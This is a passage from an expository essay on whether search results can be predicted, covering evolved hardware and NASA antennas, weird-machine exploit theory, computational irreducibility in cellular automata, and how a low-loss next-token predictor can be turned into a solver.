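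An engineer could have predicted some of this from the goal and the rules. Without a clock, the circuit had to contain feedback loops. Its only time reference was the physical behavior of its parts, which changes with temperature, so its performance had to depend on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius it was exposed to during the run, and less well outside it.

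Thompson's paper describes a single run, so we don't know whether a second would have produced the same circuit. Some details suggest that it would not. During the run, the best circuit switched from giving a high output for the lower tone to giving one for the higher tone, and the scoring method rated both equally. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, while a different member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect.

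### Antennas for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas that fit within about 15 centimeters in each direction, weighed less than 165 grams and worked at two frequencies, 7.2 and 8.47 gigahertz. They also had to send a *circularly polarized* signal, whose electric field rotates as it travels, over a wide range of directions. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, searched for designs with two genetic algorithms. The first, with a population of 200, represented an antenna arm as a small program of commands such as "go forward, adding a wire" and "turn", and allowed the arm to branch. The second, with a population of 50, represented an arm without branches by the coordinates of its bends. In both cases the computer simulated an antenna made of four copies of the arm, spaced 90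 degrees apart.

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching antenna met the mission's requirements, except that it reflected slightly too much signal in testing, which the team attributed to the test equipment. They describe it as organic-looking and think expert designers would probably not have produced it. The contractor used conventional methods to design a *quadrifilar helix*, four wires wound around a common axis. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

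Lohn and colleagues could simulate and measure how their antenna performed, and they list its advantages over the helix, but they don't explain why its particular bends work. They didn't collect statistics from repeated runs because they wanted a usable antenna. Their two algorithms gave different shapes, but this is weak evidence that the goal doesn't determine the shape, because only one algorithm allowed branches. The evolved program that describes the antenna is better evidence. In some places it uses up to a dozen turns in a row where two would give the same angle, so even someone who knew the antenna's exact shape could not have predicted the program's text.

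The mission's requirements changed while the antennas were being tested for flight. According to NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to how they scored designs. Within a month, it had designed, built and tested two new antennas. One design flew on all three satellites in March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Changing the specification took little work, but the team had to run the search again to find a shape that met it.

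Physics did narrow the possibilities. At these frequencies the waves are about 4 centimeters long, so the wires had to be on the scale of centimeters. A circularly polarized signal also calls for some kind of twist, which the contractor's helix has too. The team chose the four identical arms itself, based on experience with wire antennas.

Recent searches have produced more designs, and stranger ones. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs for gravitational wave detectors, found by a program that searched through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. In simulations, the designs outperform a leading human plan for the next generation of detectors. The physicists worked out the ideas behind some of them and left the collection open for others to study. *Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization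 and computational intelligence* describes a fully automated method that also arrives at unconventional shapes, and contrasts it with the usual practice of starting from an existing antenna. That practice makes human designs easier to predict, because someone who has seen the last three generations of a product has a good idea of the fourth. When a search starts from random strings, a predictor has no earlier designs to reason from.

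### Exploits as programs for a weird machine

An exploit's goal is to break a rule that a program is supposed to enforce, such as "nobody can read a stored secret without its password". *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, sets out a theory of how this happens. It starts from the machine the programmer has in mind, which moves between a definite set of states as it receives input. The real program simulates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which has far more states. Even the toy computer in the paper has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, so its memory alone can be in 2^2,097,152 states.

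Most of these states correspond to neither a state of the intended machine nor a step between two such states. Dullien calls them *weird states*. A programmer's mistake or a hardware fault can put a program into one, and the program usually keeps running. It then applies its normal operations to data they were never meant for, and each further input changes the weird state. For an attacker, the inputs now work like instructions to a new computer, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the security rules.

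This is why an exploit is hard to infer from its goal. The weird machine's instructions result from the details of the code and the particular weird state in which the attacker starts. Nobody designed them, so the attacker has to discover what they do. Dullien thinks infinitely many different programs are likely to achieve the same end once there is a way in. A flaw therefore doesn't determine the exploit, just as a theorem doesn't determine its proof.

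Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and releases a secret to anyone who sends the right one. An attacker should do no better than guessing among about 4 billion passwords. Dullien wrote one version that keeps the entries in a plain table and another that keeps them in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next. He imagined an attacker who can pause the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells. With the linked lists, this attacker can obtain a secret. With the table, Dullien proved that the attacker gains almost nothing, because someone unable to flip bits could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra interactions. Both versions have the same purpose and face the same attacker, so nobody could tell from the specification which one is exploitable.

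Experts often misjudge whether attackers can exploit a flaw in a real program. Dullien lists flaws, including random bit flips caused by faulty hardware, that much of the security community was convinced attackers could not use, until someone showed that they could.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't imply

Under a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, if some programs have a property of input and output behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Some writers cite the theorem to conclude that finding vulnerabilities must be impossible in general. The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose we had a perfect detector for programs that reveal a secret. Given any harmless program P, we could write a new one that runs P silently and then reveals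 a secret. The new program reveals it only if P stops, so the detector would tell us whether P stops, contradicting Turing's result.

So no tool can answer yes or no correctly for every program. But a tool may still be right about most programs people write, or catch every flaw of a certain kind if it is allowed some false alarms. Some programs can also be proved safe, as Dullien's table version is against his attacker. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to machines with finite memory, which includes all real computers. One could in principle check every state of such a machine, but the number of states is enormous. The theorem also doesn't directly cover Dullien's two servers, which are meant to behave identically until a bit flips. And it has no bearing on how long it takes to find a flaw in a given program, which is what someone predicting vulnerability reports needs to know.

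Such a predictor can foresee a good deal in general terms. Dullien argues that a more complex program gives an attacker more to work with. He also thinks security researchers could easily have predicted that most early defenses against one well-known technique would fail, because the defenses blocked particular ways of programming the weird machine and left others open. Researchers didn't need to work out the specific workaround to predict that someone would find one.

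The kinds of mistakes repeat as well. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were errors in how programs handle memory. At that rate, learning that a new vulnerability is a memory error provides only about half a bit of information. If each of a million lines of code then seemed equally likely to contain the error, identifying the line would take another 20 bits.

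## Computational irreducibility: what it says about shortcuts

A predictor that knows exactly how a search works can find out its result by running it again, even when nobody can infer the result from the search's goal. In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, asked which processes can be predicted faster than by running them. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he called a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting it takes, in effect, "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He conjectured that most processes that look complicated are of this kind. If searches are among them, predicting a finding may take as much computation as searching for it.

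### Two rules that differ in one entry

Wolfram's main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each starts with a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and a fixed rule produces one new row after another. A new cell's value depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbors. These three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table of eight entries. There are 256 such tables, and each one's number is its entries read in binary. Rule 30 is 00011110, and rule 158 is 10011110.

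| Cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first row has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. In step 1, the three cells with 001, 010 and 100 above them become 1 under both rules. In step 2, the middle cell has 111 above it, which is the one entry where the rules differ. It becomes 0 under rule 30 and 1 under rule 158. Leaving out the 0s on either side, the rows continue like this:

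| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that rule 158 has a simple formula for row n. If n is even, the row consists of n/2 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. If n is odd, it is 111 followed by (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. With this formula, one can write down row 1,000 without computing the earlier rows.

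Nobody has found such a formula for rule 30. Its left edge settles into stripes, but the cells down the middle, which start 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, look like coin tosses. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) reports that the first billion of them include 500,025,038 ones and show no repeating cycle. Treating each cell as a fair coin toss gives a log loss of 1 bit per cell. Running the rule reduces the loss to zero, but running it directly for n steps takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether computing the nth middle cell takes at least about n steps of work. The question was still open in October 2026, according to the web page *Rule 30* by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

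An automaton can look random and still have a shortcut. Wolfram sorted automata by how they look: some become uniform, some become periodic, some seem random, and some mix order with randomness. He suspected that most of the automata in the last two groups are irreducible. Rule 90, which is in the random-looking group, makes a cell 1 if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is 1. Over two steps, the influence of the cell directly above cancels out, so the same rule applies to the cells two rows up and two places to either side. It also applies at four rows and four places, eight and eight, and so on by doubling, whatever the starting row. Row 1,000 can therefore be computed from the starting row in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

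### A formal definition

Wolfram's book doesn't define irreducibility exactly. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) separates the idea that no method is faster than going through the steps from the idea that every method has to pass through the intermediate results. For example, computing 6! as 30 × 12 × 2 takes as many multiplications as the usual way but never produces 3!, 4! or 5!. Wolfram gives the example of π. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to compute its nth binary digit without computing all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. His method still takes at least about n steps.

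Zwirn and Delahaye's definition requires both. It uses *Turing machines*, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table. Let f be a function that gives a whole number for each n, such as row n of an automaton read as a binary number. An *enumerating machine* for f writes f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, up to f(n). Let T(n) be the time the most efficient enumerating machine takes to do this, ignoring constant factors.

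Another machine M *approximates* an enumerating machine if it produces intermediate data r₁, r₂, … in order, and one fixed program can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in F(i) steps. F(n) must be o(T(n)/n), meaning that it becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per value, as n grows. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerating machine.

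It follows that no method of computing an irreducible function is substantially faster than enumerating its values. Suppose M computes f(n) for every n. Since f is irreducible, M's intermediate data are almost the earlier values of f. We can add a routine that pauses M whenever it produces some rᵢ, translates rᵢ into f(i), writes it down and lets M continue. The extended machine enumerates f, so it needs at least about T(n) steps. The translations take a negligible part of T(n), so M itself must need at least about T(n) steps too. That is, T(n) = O(T_M(n)), where T_M(n) is M's running time.

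Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove that any particular function meets the definition. Their candidates include rule 30, rule 110, n!, the nth prime and 2ⁿ written in decimal, but some of these fail by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem. To compute 2^1,000,000, we can start from a small power and square about 20 times, with an occasional doubling. The result has 301,030 digits, and an ordinary computer using fast multiplication can compute it in a moment. A machine that wrote out every smaller power of 2 on the way would write about 150 billion digits. Similar methods exist for n!. In the 1870s Ernst Meissel counted the primes below a limit without finding them all, and counting this way makes it possible to find the nth prime without listing the others. No similar shortcut is known for rules 30 and 110, but the familiar way of computing them may not be the only one.

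### What the time hierarchy theorem guarantees

Some computations certainly cannot go much faster. According to the *time hierarchy theorem*, machines with somewhat more time can solve problems that no machine can solve with less. Zwirn and Delahaye give a version in which n is the length of the input, t(n) is a time limit and g(n) is any function that grows faster than log n. A machine can solve some yes-or-no problems in about t(n) × g(n) steps that no machine can solve in t(n) steps. For example, some problems take more than n² steps, even ignoring constant factors, but no more than about n² log² n.

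The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for up to t(n) steps and then give the opposite of its answer. Running another program involves some bookkeeping, so the task takes slightly more than t(n) steps. If some program solved the problem within t(n) steps, then given its own text, it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

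Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no one can significantly speed up a *universal* machine, one that can run any program. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting row. A large speed-up that worked for every starting row would speed up all programs, contrary to the theorem. This is roughly why some physicists consider rule 110 proven irreducible, though Zwirn and Delahaye list it only as a candidate. Universality doesn't exclude a shortcut for a particular starting row, such as a single 1. And the theorem's example is an artificial problem built to defeat fast programs, so we can't infer from it whether rule 30 or any problem from mathematics is similarly hard to speed up.

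### Short descriptions and long computations

All of this concerns infinitely many values of n. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any single finite output d is `print "d"`. The first billion middle cells of rule 30 fit in a 125-megabyte file, and a program that contains the file can output any of them immediately. A published proof is also a single finite text, so it is never irreducible in the formal sense, although somebody had to find the proof before anyone could write the program that prints it.

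In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett defined the *logical depth* of a single text as, roughly, the time a universal machine takes to produce it from its shortest description. (The exact definition also allows slightly longer descriptions.) A million 0s have little depth for their length, because a short program prints them quickly. Random digits also have little depth, because their shortest description is the digits themselves, which a machine can print quickly. A deep text has a short description but takes a very long time to produce from it. The middle column of rule 30 has a short description (a table with eight entries and the number of cells), so it is deep if there is no shortcut for computing it.

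The first proof that an enumeration finds is another example. A program that checks strings of symbols in order of length until one proves a given theorem needs only the theorem, the axioms and the checker, which might take a few thousand bits. If the proof it finds is 10,000 symbols long, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, the program has to go through some 10^16,990 strings. A program that prints the proof directly runs instantly but may need about 56,000 bits to store it. So the proof is deep unless another program about as short as the enumerating one reaches it much faster. A mathematical theory that makes the proof easy to find would provide such a program, if the theory is short enough.

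The proof that mathematicians publish is usually not the first in such a list. A predictor needs bits for the proof's notation and detours, as it does for random digits, whereas a deep passage takes computing time or bits, depending on whether the predictor does the computation. We can't calculate a text's depth in general, because no program can find the shortest description of every text. But Bennett proved that a fast program is very unlikely to turn a shallow text into a deep one (the *slow growth law*). A deep text is therefore evidence of a long computation somewhere in its history. A predictor that has stored the results of that computation need not repeat it when reading the text.

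### How much prediction irreducibility excludes

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the outcome of an irreducible process may still be predictable in the ordinary sense. Wolfram's idea can be made precise in several ways, and each rules out at most perfect prediction. If irreducible processes are those that can run any program, Turing's result implies that no single algorithm can correctly predict whether they will halt on every input, but several algorithms might still each be right about a large class of inputs.

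Zwirn and Delahaye's version of irreducibility compares how computing times grow, so its guarantee holds only as n goes to infinity. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, a colony of bacteria doubles every generation. Counting the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions after n generations, while doubling a number takes n steps. But if each doubling comes with enough extra work, counting is faster for about the first ten generations. On another reading of irreducibility, predicting the process exactly is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, though a fast method may still approximate it well.

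Scientists don't expect forecasts to be perfect. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two weather forecasters who are both right on 6 days out of 10, one always 60 percent confident and the other always 90 percent. Their Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and are better when lower, are 0.48 and 0.66. Log loss also grades forecasts by degree. It averages 0.97 bits a day for the cautious forecaster and 1.42 for the bold one, which is worse than the 1 bit from always giving a 50 percent chance.

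The objection is right about what the formal definition guarantees, and it matters for predictors because any partial clue lowers log loss. A partial clue helps a solver less. For example, 84 × 96 = 8064 is very close to 8051 but is no use as a factorization of it. The objection also doesn't provide a way to predict the middle column of rule 30. Ruling out even approximate predictions would require the stronger claim that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing. Irreducibility doesn't imply this, and nobody has proved it for rule 30.

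### Predicting at a larger scale

Some automata that seem irreducible become predictable if we ask only about large patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), divided the rows into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single new cell. A mapping P determines the new cell's value, which is 0 or 1 or, in some versions, another symbol. This *coarse-graining* succeeds if there is an automaton B such that running the original automaton A for N steps and then applying P gives the same result as applying P first and then running B for one step, or P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

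Rule 146, which looks random, is an example. It makes a cell 1 only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0. The new cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if all three cells above it are 1. This is because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in the row above. Those five can arise only from seven in the row above them, and those seven only from nine, which make up three whole blocks.

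This gives a shortcut for one kind of question, such as whether a given block will be 111 after 300 steps. It will be only if it was at the center of 603 consecutive 1s at the start, so for a random starting row the answer is practically always no. But the shortcut predicts only the shrinking of long runs of 1s, not the random-looking texture that made the rule interesting.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. For rule 110, one of their mappings gives rule 0, which turns every cell into 0. This mapping works because the pattern 01010 has no predecessor under rule 110, so it can't appear after the first row. They call this prediction trivial. They found no coarse-graining for the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and didn't know whether the obstacle was limited computing power or something deeper. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of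 cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that nearly all automata allow a coarse-graining at a large enough scale.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes from this work that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse view, but that goes further than the results, which include 16 failures. A coarse prediction is also useful only if it answers a question that somebody has. Coarse predictions of the weather often do. A prediction that a theorem will have a long algebraic proof may be correct and save a predictor a few bits, but it leaves most of the proof unpredicted.

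### Must a prediction contain the process?

Whether a predictor has to search depends partly on what happens inside it, regardless of its speed. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) raise a question of this kind because it bears on free will. They imagine a cook called John who, while deciding what to make for breakfast, remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer in a locked safe, which scanned him and his apartment the night before, predicts the same omelette. Krumm and Müller ask whether its computation had to contain something that corresponds to John's memory of his wife. If so, his thoughts are in a sense the source of his choice, even though a machine predicted it.

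Krumm and Müller call this property *computational sourcehood*. They conjecture that a universal machine, which can reproduce the output of any program, typically does so by simulating the program's computation step by step. Irreducibility is mainly about speed, whereas sourcehood would apply to slow methods too.

The conjecture can't hold for all programs. Krumm and Müller describe one that computes an enormous prime number and then stops without any output. A universal machine can recognize this program and stop at once, since the result is always the same. So they restrict the conjecture to a large and varied set of programs. It is also hard to say what counts as an image. They first require that some simple function can read the program's current state from the universal machine's state.

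This condition is too weak, because even a machine that only counts time would qualify as simulating every program. A function could take the count, run the program itself for that many steps and report the state. Limiting the function to time proportional to the length of its input doesn't prevent this. The condition also excludes some real simulations. A universal machine could simulate a program faithfully but keep nearly all of the program's memory encrypted, decrypting only the cell it needs at each moment. No simple function could then read the state.

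Krumm and Müller's final version requires a function that preserves structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine. They have no general definition of "similar" and did not settle the conjecture. Even a proof would not directly cover trained predictors, because it would be about machines that can reproduce every program, while a predictor only has to do well on the records it is given. But anyone who looks for a search inside a network faces both of their difficulties. The method used to read out the search could be doing the searching itself, and it could also miss a real search because it can't read the form the search takes.

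### An irreducible search with an easy result

The definitions above describe the path of one fixed rule. A finding usually has many paths leading to it, and a predictor can take a different one. Factoring 8051 shows how different these paths can be. In 1975, John Pollard published a factoring method that repeatedly squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number to be factored. Starting from 2, this gives 5, 26, 677, 7474, 2839 and 871. The method compares the first term with the second, the second with the fourth and the third with the sixth. The last pair differs by 871 − 677 = 194, and Euclid's algorithm finds that 97 divides both 194 and 8051.

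Nobody knows a general way to jump ahead in such a sequence when the number is large. Computing the millionth term seems to require computing all the terms before it, so the search may well be irreducible. But its result can be obtained without running it, because Fermat's method finds the same factors on its first attempt.

The search for coarse-grainings is itself a case like this. There are 2^(2^N) ways to map the states of an N-cell block to 0 and 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried them all, which limited them to N = 4 for this kind of mapping. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached N = 7 on an ordinary laptop. Trying every mapping for N = 7 would have taken more than 10^27 years at a millisecond each.

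Their program fills in a mapping one block at a time and gives up on it at the first contradiction. In one example, with blocks of two cells (N = 2), it looks for a mapping from rule 196 to rule 192 and tries mapping 00 to 0 and 01 to 1. Two steps of rule 196 turn the cells 000100 into 01, which maps to 1. Mapping the cells first gives 010, which rule 192 turns into 0. Because the results differ, this single check excludes the 4 of the 16 possible mappings that include both choices. The program still finds every mapping that works, but skips most of the steps in the original search. For blocks larger than 4, it found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules.

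The path a search takes matters more when a goal has many solutions. The genetic algorithms that designed NASA's antennas made random choices. Someone with the exact program, the simulator and the random numbers could rerun the search and get the same antenna, and there may be no quicker way to learn its precise shape. Someone who just needs a working antenna could design a different one, as the contractor did with its helix, but predicting the published design requires that exact shape. If the record doesn't include the random numbers, rerunning the program would probably produce a different antenna. Irreducibility then makes little difference, because the predictor lacks information that no amount of computation can supply.

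So to argue that a predictor must do a lot of work, we also have to assume that the problem itself is hard, meaning that every method of solving it takes a long time, not just the one the finder used. Whether a problem is hard in this sense is at least a well-defined question if it has a fast checker. Zwirn cites a theorem by Leonid Levin that such problems have a best method, up to a constant factor. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time and checks their outputs. If some program of k bits finds the answer in t steps, Levin's method needs roughly 2ᵏ × t steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2ᵏ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but for a program of 1,000 bits it is about 10^301, so the method is impractical. The method also doesn't show how long the best program takes.

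Cryptographers state their hardness assumptions explicitly, for instance that factoring is hard for the product of two large primes chosen at random. The theorems that mathematicians try to prove and the programs that attackers examine don't come from a specified random process. The evidence that such a theorem is hard to prove, or such a program hard to exploit, is mostly that past attempts have failed.

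## How a good predictor can be turned into a solver

If a problem is hard for every method, no fast predictor can predict its answers well, because anyone could use that predictor to find them. Philosophers made similar arguments before language models existed. They mostly considered predictions made with certainty, so their argument needs some changes before it applies to a system that outputs probabilities.

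### Popper, MacIntyre and Vinge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because history depends on the growth of knowledge and we cannot anticipate today what we will learn only tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he derived this from the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper thought that any attempt to do so would produce an answer only after the event.

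Alasdair MacIntyre made the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. By describing a rim, spokes and a hub, the first person invents the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had a similar problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment theory website Arbital, says more generally that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position,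 you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself.

### Foreseeing a discovery without its content

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. One can also predict the effects of a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. For example, an insurer can estimate how a cure for a common disease would change life expectancy.

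The main objection in Mises Wire is that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and nobody knows now, then nobody knows it now. That doesn't show there will be any such knowledge, just as a teacher can't show that students will fail some questions by saying they won't know the answers they don't know. The objection works against Popper's claim to have a logical proof about history, but not against MacIntyre's point that fully describing the wheel is inventing it. MacIntyre's point matters more for predicting records, because a record of an invention contains that description.

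Vinge's principle needs a limit on the predictor's time. A reader of the Arbital article commented that one could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one second per position, a person would take more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The principle also fails for simple games. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that anyone who has learned to play tic-tac-toe properly can draw against a perfect opponent.

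A more serious complication is that a probabilistic forecast of a strong player's moves can be calibrated without enabling you to play well. A LessWrong article on Vinge's idea gives the example of forecasting Deep Blue's moves by assigning every legal move the same probability. With 20 legal moves, each gets 5 percent, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated because moves given 5 percent happen 5 percent of the time. If a second player, RandomBlue, picked its moves at random from this forecast, you would give both players the same probabilities for the next move, but you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

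But a better forecast makes a better RandomBlue. The even forecast has a log loss of log2(20), or 4.3 bits a move. If you could always give Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 1/2, your loss would be 1 bit a move and RandomBlue would make the same move half the time. It would still match all of Deep Blue's choices in a 40-move game only once in 2^40 attempts, or about a trillion. Chess players can't take back their moves and try again until they win, but someone with a quick checker can do essentially that, which allows an exact version of the argument.

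### The exact version

Suppose a predictor reads a problem and then writes out a candidate answer, drawing each token at random with the probability it assigns. Let T be the time this takes for a whole candidate and V the time the checker needs. Let p be the total probability that the predictor gives to candidates the checker would accept. Now build a solver that draws a candidate, checks it and starts again if it fails. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the solver needs 1/p attempts on average. Its expected time is

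(T + V)/p.

Suppose also that no solver has an expected time below S. Then (T + V)/p is at least S, and p is at most (T + V)/S. The record contains one acceptable answer, which can't have received more probability than all the acceptable answers together. The predictor's loss on it is therefore at least

log2(1/p) ≥ log2 S − log2(T + V).

If every solver needs 2^60 steps and the predictor and checker together take 2^45, the loss is at least 15 bits. The predictor can reduce the loss by doing more computation, but it can eliminate the loss only by doing about as much as a solver would.

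For the list of products and prime factors, the bound is small. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time, or very roughly 2^67 operations. A language model that performs 10^12 operations per token performs about 2^47 over 100 tokens. If no faster factoring method exists, its loss on the factors of such numbers must be at least about 20 bits. The first factor alone is about 415 bits long. In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed how to compute a factor quickly from the first half of its bits, so a predictor that used his method could lose about 207 bits on that half and then predict everything else correctly. Nobody has shown that a fast predictor must lose that much, or how one could lose only 20 bits.

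The argument requires a predictor that can generate candidates. A program that only scored finished lines could multiply the two factors and give a correct line probability 1. It would then have zero loss without being able to factor anything. Next-token training rules this out because the model must assign its probabilities before it sees the factors.

T covers only the work done while predicting. A solver built from a trained model also has the information stored in the model's parameters, so S must be the time needed by solvers that start with the same information.

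### Levin search and its relatives

The same ratio of time to probability appears in older work on general problem solving. Levin's universal search is close to using a predictor with no information about the problem. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. We get a particular k-bit program with probability 2^−k, and if it finds the answer in t steps, the expected time is about t divided by 2^−k, or 2^k × t, which is Levin's bound. A trained predictor that gives the right program a probability higher than 2^−k reduces the time in proportion.

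In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic probability theory, called this ratio the *conceptual jump size* of a problem: the time needed to generate and test a solution, divided by the probability the system gave that solution beforehand. Levin's schedule finds the solution in at most about twice the jump size. Solomonoff wanted the system to update its probabilities after each solved problem, so that a good teacher could arrange a series of problems with no jump too large. For example, finding a 1,000-bit solution by tossing coins is hopeless. But if the system has already learned 30 useful building blocks and the solution combines four of them, it has only 30^4, or 810,000, combinations to try.

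Gowers's measure of how hard a proof is to find uses the same two quantities. It is 2^k + t for a k-bit hint that takes time t to use. Adding them is right if experts can dismiss a bad hint almost at once. If ruling out a bad hint takes as long as using the good one, the total time is the product 2^k × t, as in Levin's search.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues applied the idea to puzzles in a method called *Levin tree search*. A neural network gives a probability to each possible move, and the program examines positions in increasing order of depth divided by the probability of the path leading to them. If a solution has depth d and its path has probability π, the program examines at most about d/π positions before finding it. This is because every path examined earlier has a length of at most d/π times its probability. The probabilities of paths that end in different places add up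 to at most 1, so the paths' total length is at most d/π.

Suppose the solution takes ten moves and there are four choices at each step. If the network gives every choice equal probability, the limit is 10 × 4^10, or about 10 million positions. If it gives each correct move a probability of 1/2, the limit falls to 10 × 2^10, or 10,240. The network's log loss on the solution falls from 20 bits to 10, and each bit of improvement halves the limit. So lowering a predictor's loss on solutions makes it a better guide for finding them, even when it can't write one out on the first attempt.

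### A hash and a 40-bit plaintext

Suppose a line of training text gives the hash of a random 40-bit string and then the string itself. The hash is long enough that practically no other string fits it, and the only way to recover the string is to test candidates. The predictor can run 2^30 tests, enough to check about a billion of the roughly trillion possible strings.

First suppose that the predictor has to predict the whole string at once. Its billion tests have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right string, in which case its loss is zero. Otherwise it spreads its probability over the remaining strings, and its loss is about 0.001 bits below 40. Its average loss is 39.96 bits, so the billion tests reduce its average loss by 0.04 bits.

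Suppose instead that the predictor predicts one bit at a time and sees each correct bit before predicting the next, as a language model does in training. For the first ten bits, it runs no tests and gives each possible value a probability of 1/2. Its loss is then 10 bits, and only 2^30 strings begin with those ten bits. It tests them all, finds the right one and predicts the last 30 bits with no loss. With 2^c tests, the total loss is 40 − c bits, so each doubling of the computation reduces the loss by one bit.

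| Candidates tested | Average loss, whole string at once | Loss, bit by bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2^20 | 40.00 | 20 |
| 2^30 | 39.96 | 10 |
| 2^35 | 38.71 | 5 |
| 2^39 | 19.50 | 1 |
| 2^40 | 0 | 0 |

Trying all strings in turn takes 2^39 tests on average, so by the bound a predictor with 2^30 tests must lose at least 9 bits. The bit-by-bit predictor comes within one bit of this. (A language model gets a fresh budget for each token. With 2^30 tests before every bit, the loss would be about 8 bits, for more tests in total.)

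Even one test helps, because only two candidates remain after 39 bits, and testing one of them settles the last bit. Training therefore favors a little search at the end of such a line long before the model can do a lot of it. This assumes that the model can compute the hash, which is not easy in a single pass. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 64 rounds that must run one after another.

The bit-by-bit predictor saves 30 of the 40 bits, but it is useless for cracking hashes. Using it as a solver requires guessing the first ten bits and letting it search for the rest, which takes 1,024 guesses on average. That comes to 2^40 tests, slightly worse than trying all strings in turn. Its predictions were good because the record supplied the first ten bits. Proofs are probably similar. Once a reader of the unit distance proof has seen the suggestion to use fields of increasing degree, much of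 what follows is easier to guess, so a predictor could do well on most of the text without being able to come up with the suggestion.

### Predictions that are barely better than guessing

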